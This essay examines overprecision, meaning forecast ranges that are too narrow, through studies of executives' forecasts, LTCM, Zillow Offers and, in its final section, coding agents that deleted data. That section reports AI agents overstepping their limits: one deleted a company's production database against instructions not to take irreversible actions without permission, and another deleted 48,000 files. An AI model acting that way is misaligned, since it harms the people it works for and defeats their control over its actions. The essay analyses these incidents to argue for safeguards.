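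Over the whole period, the executives missed about equally often in both directions, so the main problem was that their ranges were too narrow. If the errors were normal and averaged zero, a coverage of 36.3% would imply a k of 0.37. Comparing the ranges with the market's history gives a similar k of 0.34, since the average range was 14.5 percentage points wide and the middle 80% of yearly returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. An investor with a k close to these values would stake seven or eight times the right amount.

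The 44-point shortfall in coverage is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The thousands of forecasts concern only about ten separate years of returns, but Ben-David and colleagues allowed for this overlap and found a standard error of 7.8 points. Those years included two crashes, but coverage was also too low in the calm years. A Japanese study that repeated the survey with chief executives found the same coverage, 36.3%.

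The executives widened their ranges when option prices implied more volatility, mostly by lowering the bottom figure, but by much too little. They did better on the average return over the next ten years, with ranges of 9.4 points against a historical 12.4. They may have recognised their ignorance about the long-run average, or they may have narrowed their ranges too little for the longer period. If yearly returns are independent, a ten-year average varies about a third as much as a single year's return, so someone who gives similar ranges for both will look better calibrated about the average.

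Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be why executives give ranges that are too narrow. Ben-David and colleagues asked them how many years it takes to turn one dollar into a million by doubling it every year. Just over half came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who were further off didn't give noticeably narrower ranges.

### Whether their companies take more risk

Ben-David and colleagues matched some of the forecasts to company accounts. The executives gave both an expected return and a range, so the researchers could separate overprecision from optimism, which meant expecting a higher return than other executives did. The table shows how much more a company invested or owed when its executive was one standard deviation more overprecise or optimistic than others in the same survey. On average, the companies invested 8.7% of their assets a year and had debts worth 22.5% of their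 assets.

| Trait of the executive | Extra investment, as a share of assets | Extra debt, as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Overprecise about the next year | +0.2 points (could be chance) | +1.3 points |
| Overprecise about the next ten years | +0.6 points | +0.5 points (could be chance) |
| Optimistic about the next year | +0.3 points (could be chance) | 0.0 points |
| Optimistic about the next ten years | +0.8 points (borderline) | +0.2 points (could be chance) |

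The debt figures are the better evidence about variance. A company that borrows heavily goes bankrupt if its income falls far enough, so an executive who underestimates how much income fluctuates will think heavy borrowing is safe. Optimism about the market had no clear link with debt. But one measure of overprecision was clearly linked with debt and not investment, and the other with investment and not debt, so the pattern is less consistent than the theory suggests.

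The effects are also far smaller than the stake formula implies. The average executive's range implied a standard deviation of 5.5%, compared with roughly 1.1% for an executive who was one standard deviation more overprecise. Someone who believes the spread is a fifth as large should stake 25 times as much, but companies with these more overprecise executives owed only about 6% more. Finance chiefs don't decide alone, and lenders limit how much a company can borrow. A stock market forecast is also only a rough guide to what an executive believes about the company. In one survey, executives who were one standard deviation more overprecise about the market were about 0.4 standard deviations more overprecise about their own projects.

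Companies with ambitious plans might choose confident finance chiefs, so Ben-David and colleagues compared investment in the two years before and after a new finance chief arrived. Investment rose by 0.7 points more for each standard deviation of overprecision about the next ten years, but overprecision about the next year made no clear difference. A company already planning to expand could still produce this pattern by hiring a confident chief, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that overprecision caused the investment.

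### Margins and trades

In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, people left too small a margin against the worse error because of how confident they felt. This makes it less likely that they had merely misunderstood the payoffs.

Suppose that each minute a traveller arrives late is nine times as bad as each minute spent waiting. If travel times are normally distributed, the traveller should leave early enough to be late only 10% of the time. With k = 0.5, the traveller allows half the right margin and is late 26% of the time, which raises the average loss by about a quarter. This penalty is much milder than an investor's at the same k.

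Trading records involve people's own money, but they don't include forecasts. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes how the economists Barber and Odean (2001) used gender as a proxy for overconfidence. They cited evidence that men tend to be more overconfident than women and predicted that men would therefore trade more. In the accounts of over 35,000 households between 1991 and 1997, men traded 45% more than women. Trading reduced men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72.

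Investors who trust noisy estimates too much would trade frequently, because small apparent differences between shares would seem to justify the cost of a trade. But the evidence that men are more overconfident does not separate overprecision from overestimation and overplacement. *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, from UC Davis, also reports other differences between the men and women in the sample. Men tended to choose smaller companies with higher market risk, and 62.5% of men reported good or extensive investment experience, compared with 47.8% of women. Some people may also trade because they enjoy it. So although the records are good evidence that frequent trading is expensive, they only weakly support the claim that narrow forecasts cause it.

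### What a single failure can show

Collins warns that people who blame a downfall on overconfidence have rarely assessed that confidence before the fact. Selection makes the problem worse, because people write about the funds that suffer large losses. The chance of a loss at least three times the believed standard deviation is 0.13% if that belief is correct (k = 1) and 6.7% if the believed standard deviation is half the true one (k = 0.5). Such a loss would therefore be strong evidence of overprecision in a fund chosen in advance. But among 1,000 perfectly calibrated, independent funds, there is a 74% chance that at least one will have a loss that large.

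A case is more informative if someone recorded the forecast beforehand, or if the decision-maker later widened the forecast and chose differently. Zillow partly meets both conditions. Long-Term Capital Management meets only part of the first, and the data deletions by coding agents meet neither.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bet mostly that small price differences between similar securities would shrink. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own, so a fall of about 4% in the value of its positions would wipe out its capital. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, many of the price differences widened at the same time. LTCM lost about 90% of its capital that year, and a group of banks took it over for about $3.6 billion.

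*Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) concludes from public information that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and concentrated its bets. The paper's 1999 version adds that the fund used the same covariance matrix (a table of how prices vary and move together) both to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Risk measured this way comes out too low, as in Pafka and Kondor's simulations. Jorion compares the fund's bets to selling options, which brings in a steady income until an extreme event causes a large loss. A short record of such bets may include the income but no large loss.

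A wrong estimate of the average return seems a less likely explanation for LTCM's losses. The banks that took over its positions got their money back by early 2000, which suggests that many of the bets were sound for an owner who could wait. However, the banks came in after prices had moved against the fund, so their result is weak evidence about the average return at the prices LTCM paid.

Incentives are harder to rule out. According to the encyclopedia article *Long-Term Capital Management*, LTCM paid the Swiss bank UBS $300 million in 1997 for an option to buy a million of its own shares, then worth $800 million. The holder of such an option gains if the shares rise and can't lose more than the premium, so greater risk makes the option more valuable, just as it benefited the manager with capped losses. But the deal also had a tax advantage, and the partners had much of their own wealth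 in the fund, so they stood to lose heavily if it failed.

If LTCM sized its positions by its estimate of risk, a wider forecast would probably have led it to take smaller ones. At half the size, the same price movements would have cost it about 45% of its capital, and it might have survived. But if the fund's short record contained no crisis, a normal distribution based on it could have made the events of 1998 seem almost impossible even with every standard deviation doubled. LTCM needed evidence from earlier crises, or a limit on borrowing that didn't depend on its own estimate of risk.

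### Zillow Offers

The American property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell within a few months. To do this safely, it had to predict prices three to six months ahead. Zillow Group (2021) said on a November earnings call that it had tested its forecasting with historical data and simulations. It had also publicly committed to keeping its average result per home within 2% of breaking even.

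In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made a gain of 5.76% because prices rose faster than its models predicted. It then bought many more homes, and in the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). House prices continued to rise, but more slowly than Zillow had expected, and it forecast a loss of 5–7% per home for the fourth quarter. Zillow Group (2021) announced in a press release that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240–265 million. The chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the "observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021).

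If Zillow had expected its results to stay within 2% of breaking even in 95% of quarters, a result nearly 6% away should have occurred less than once in 50 million quarters. It had one such quarter and expected another within the same year. But the 2% was a target, not a formal forecast, so this is only a rough measure of what Zillow believed.

Buying many homes protects a buyer from pricing errors only to the extent that the errors are independent. If each price estimate typically missed by 5% and the misses were independent, the average miss over 9,680 homes would typically be only about 0.05%. Nearly all of Zillow's homes depended on the same forecast of house-price growth, so an error in that forecast would not average out.

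#### Overpayment and volume targets

Zillow may simply have had the wrong average. Carlson (2021) notes in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* that American house prices had risen by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, the biggest yearly rise in the index's history. A buyer who expected that pace to continue would have paid too much. Fortune (2021) reported that Bank of America examined a sample of Zillow's homes and found that Zillow had listed them for an average of 5% more than it paid, often had to cut those prices by about 6%, and was heading for a loss of about 2%.

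But overprecision can itself cause overpayment. Sellers know more about their homes than an algorithm does, so they tend to accept offers that are too high and reject those that are too low (Mind Matters, 2021). Suppose Zillow's offers are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5%, and sellers accept whenever an offer exceeds the home's true value. Zillow then overpays by an average of 4% on the homes it buys. With k = 0.5, it would expect to overpay by only 2% and would lower its offers too little. This is the optimizer's curse, but with the sellers doing the selecting.

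Pressure to grow is a more serious rival explanation. Zillow was behind its competitor Opendoor, and employees described a push to catch up called Project Ketchup. One told a reporter that the company was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50–60%, according to Inman (2021). (Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, so the two may have counted different groups.)

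Investors have sued Zillow, alleging that it misled them. They claim that between about late May and August 2021, managers raised offers by an average of 4–8% above what the algorithm and pricing analysts recommended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). The court's order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) describes further allegations that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter and that cuts to contractors' pay created a backlog of unrenovated homes. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

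If the claim is true, the increases could explain the entire 5–7% loss, even if the algorithm's own prices were right. They can't easily explain the unexpected second-quarter gain, since Zillow presumably bought most of those homes before the increases began. The backlog would have made any forecasting error worse, because an error in the growth rate grows the longer a home stays unsold.

#### What happened when Zillow widened its forecast

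Zillow is the only one of these cases with direct evidence of how a wider forecast affected the decision. Barton said that the company could have called the pandemic and its aftermath exceptional and carried on, but decided it would be naive not to expect similar shocks again. With the new assumptions, its model of the business showed a high chance that Zillow Offers would at some point endanger the whole company. To make a steady profit, Zillow would have had to use its own capital to grow the business to perhaps 10 or 20 times its size, and it closed the business instead.

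This fits the theory well, because the wider forecast mattered most for the risk of ruin at a larger scale. But Barton also gave other reasons for closing, including the small share of customers the business served. He is also a defendant in the investors' lawsuit, and an unpredictable market is a more convenient explanation for him than deliberate overbidding. His account is good evidence that a wider forecast can change such a decision, but it doesn't establish that a narrow one caused the losses.

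### Coding agents that deleted data

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent was working on a routine task when it found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

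The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer. The agent described the deletion as irreversible, listed the safety rules it had broken and concluded, "I should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". This is limited evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action after learning how it turned out, whatever led to the action. Before the deletion, nobody recorded how likely the agent thought it was that the volume contained anything important.

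Even a recorded probability might not reveal overprecision, because the volume either contained data the company needed or it didn't, and with only two outcomes a distribution can be too narrow only if its average is also wrong. The agent may also have estimated the danger correctly and ignored it, or never estimated it. It had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission, so a failure to follow instructions explains the case at least as well as a bad forecast.

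Even a rough forecast should have been enough to stop an agent that weighed the consequences, as long as the forecast didn't put the risk at practically zero. If Crane could have answered a question in one minute, and we count only the 30 hours (1,800 minutes) of lost time as harm, asking was worthwhile if the chance of deleting something important was above 1 in 1,800. An agent that put the chance at even 1% would have expected to lose 18 minutes by acting and one by asking.

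The way permissions and backups were set up made the mistake possible and damaging. Crane blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. He said at first that the last three months of reservations were gone, which suggests the newest backup he could then use was about three months old. With a recent backup, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion quickly, and the agent would have had much less reason to wait.

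*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that another agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is over 400 files a second, much too fast for a person to notice the first wrong deletion and prevent most of the rest. The kind of feedback that corrects a thermostat's errors would come too late. When an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, safeguards need to be in place before it acts. A login without permission to delete would have saved PocketOS's data whatever the agent believed.
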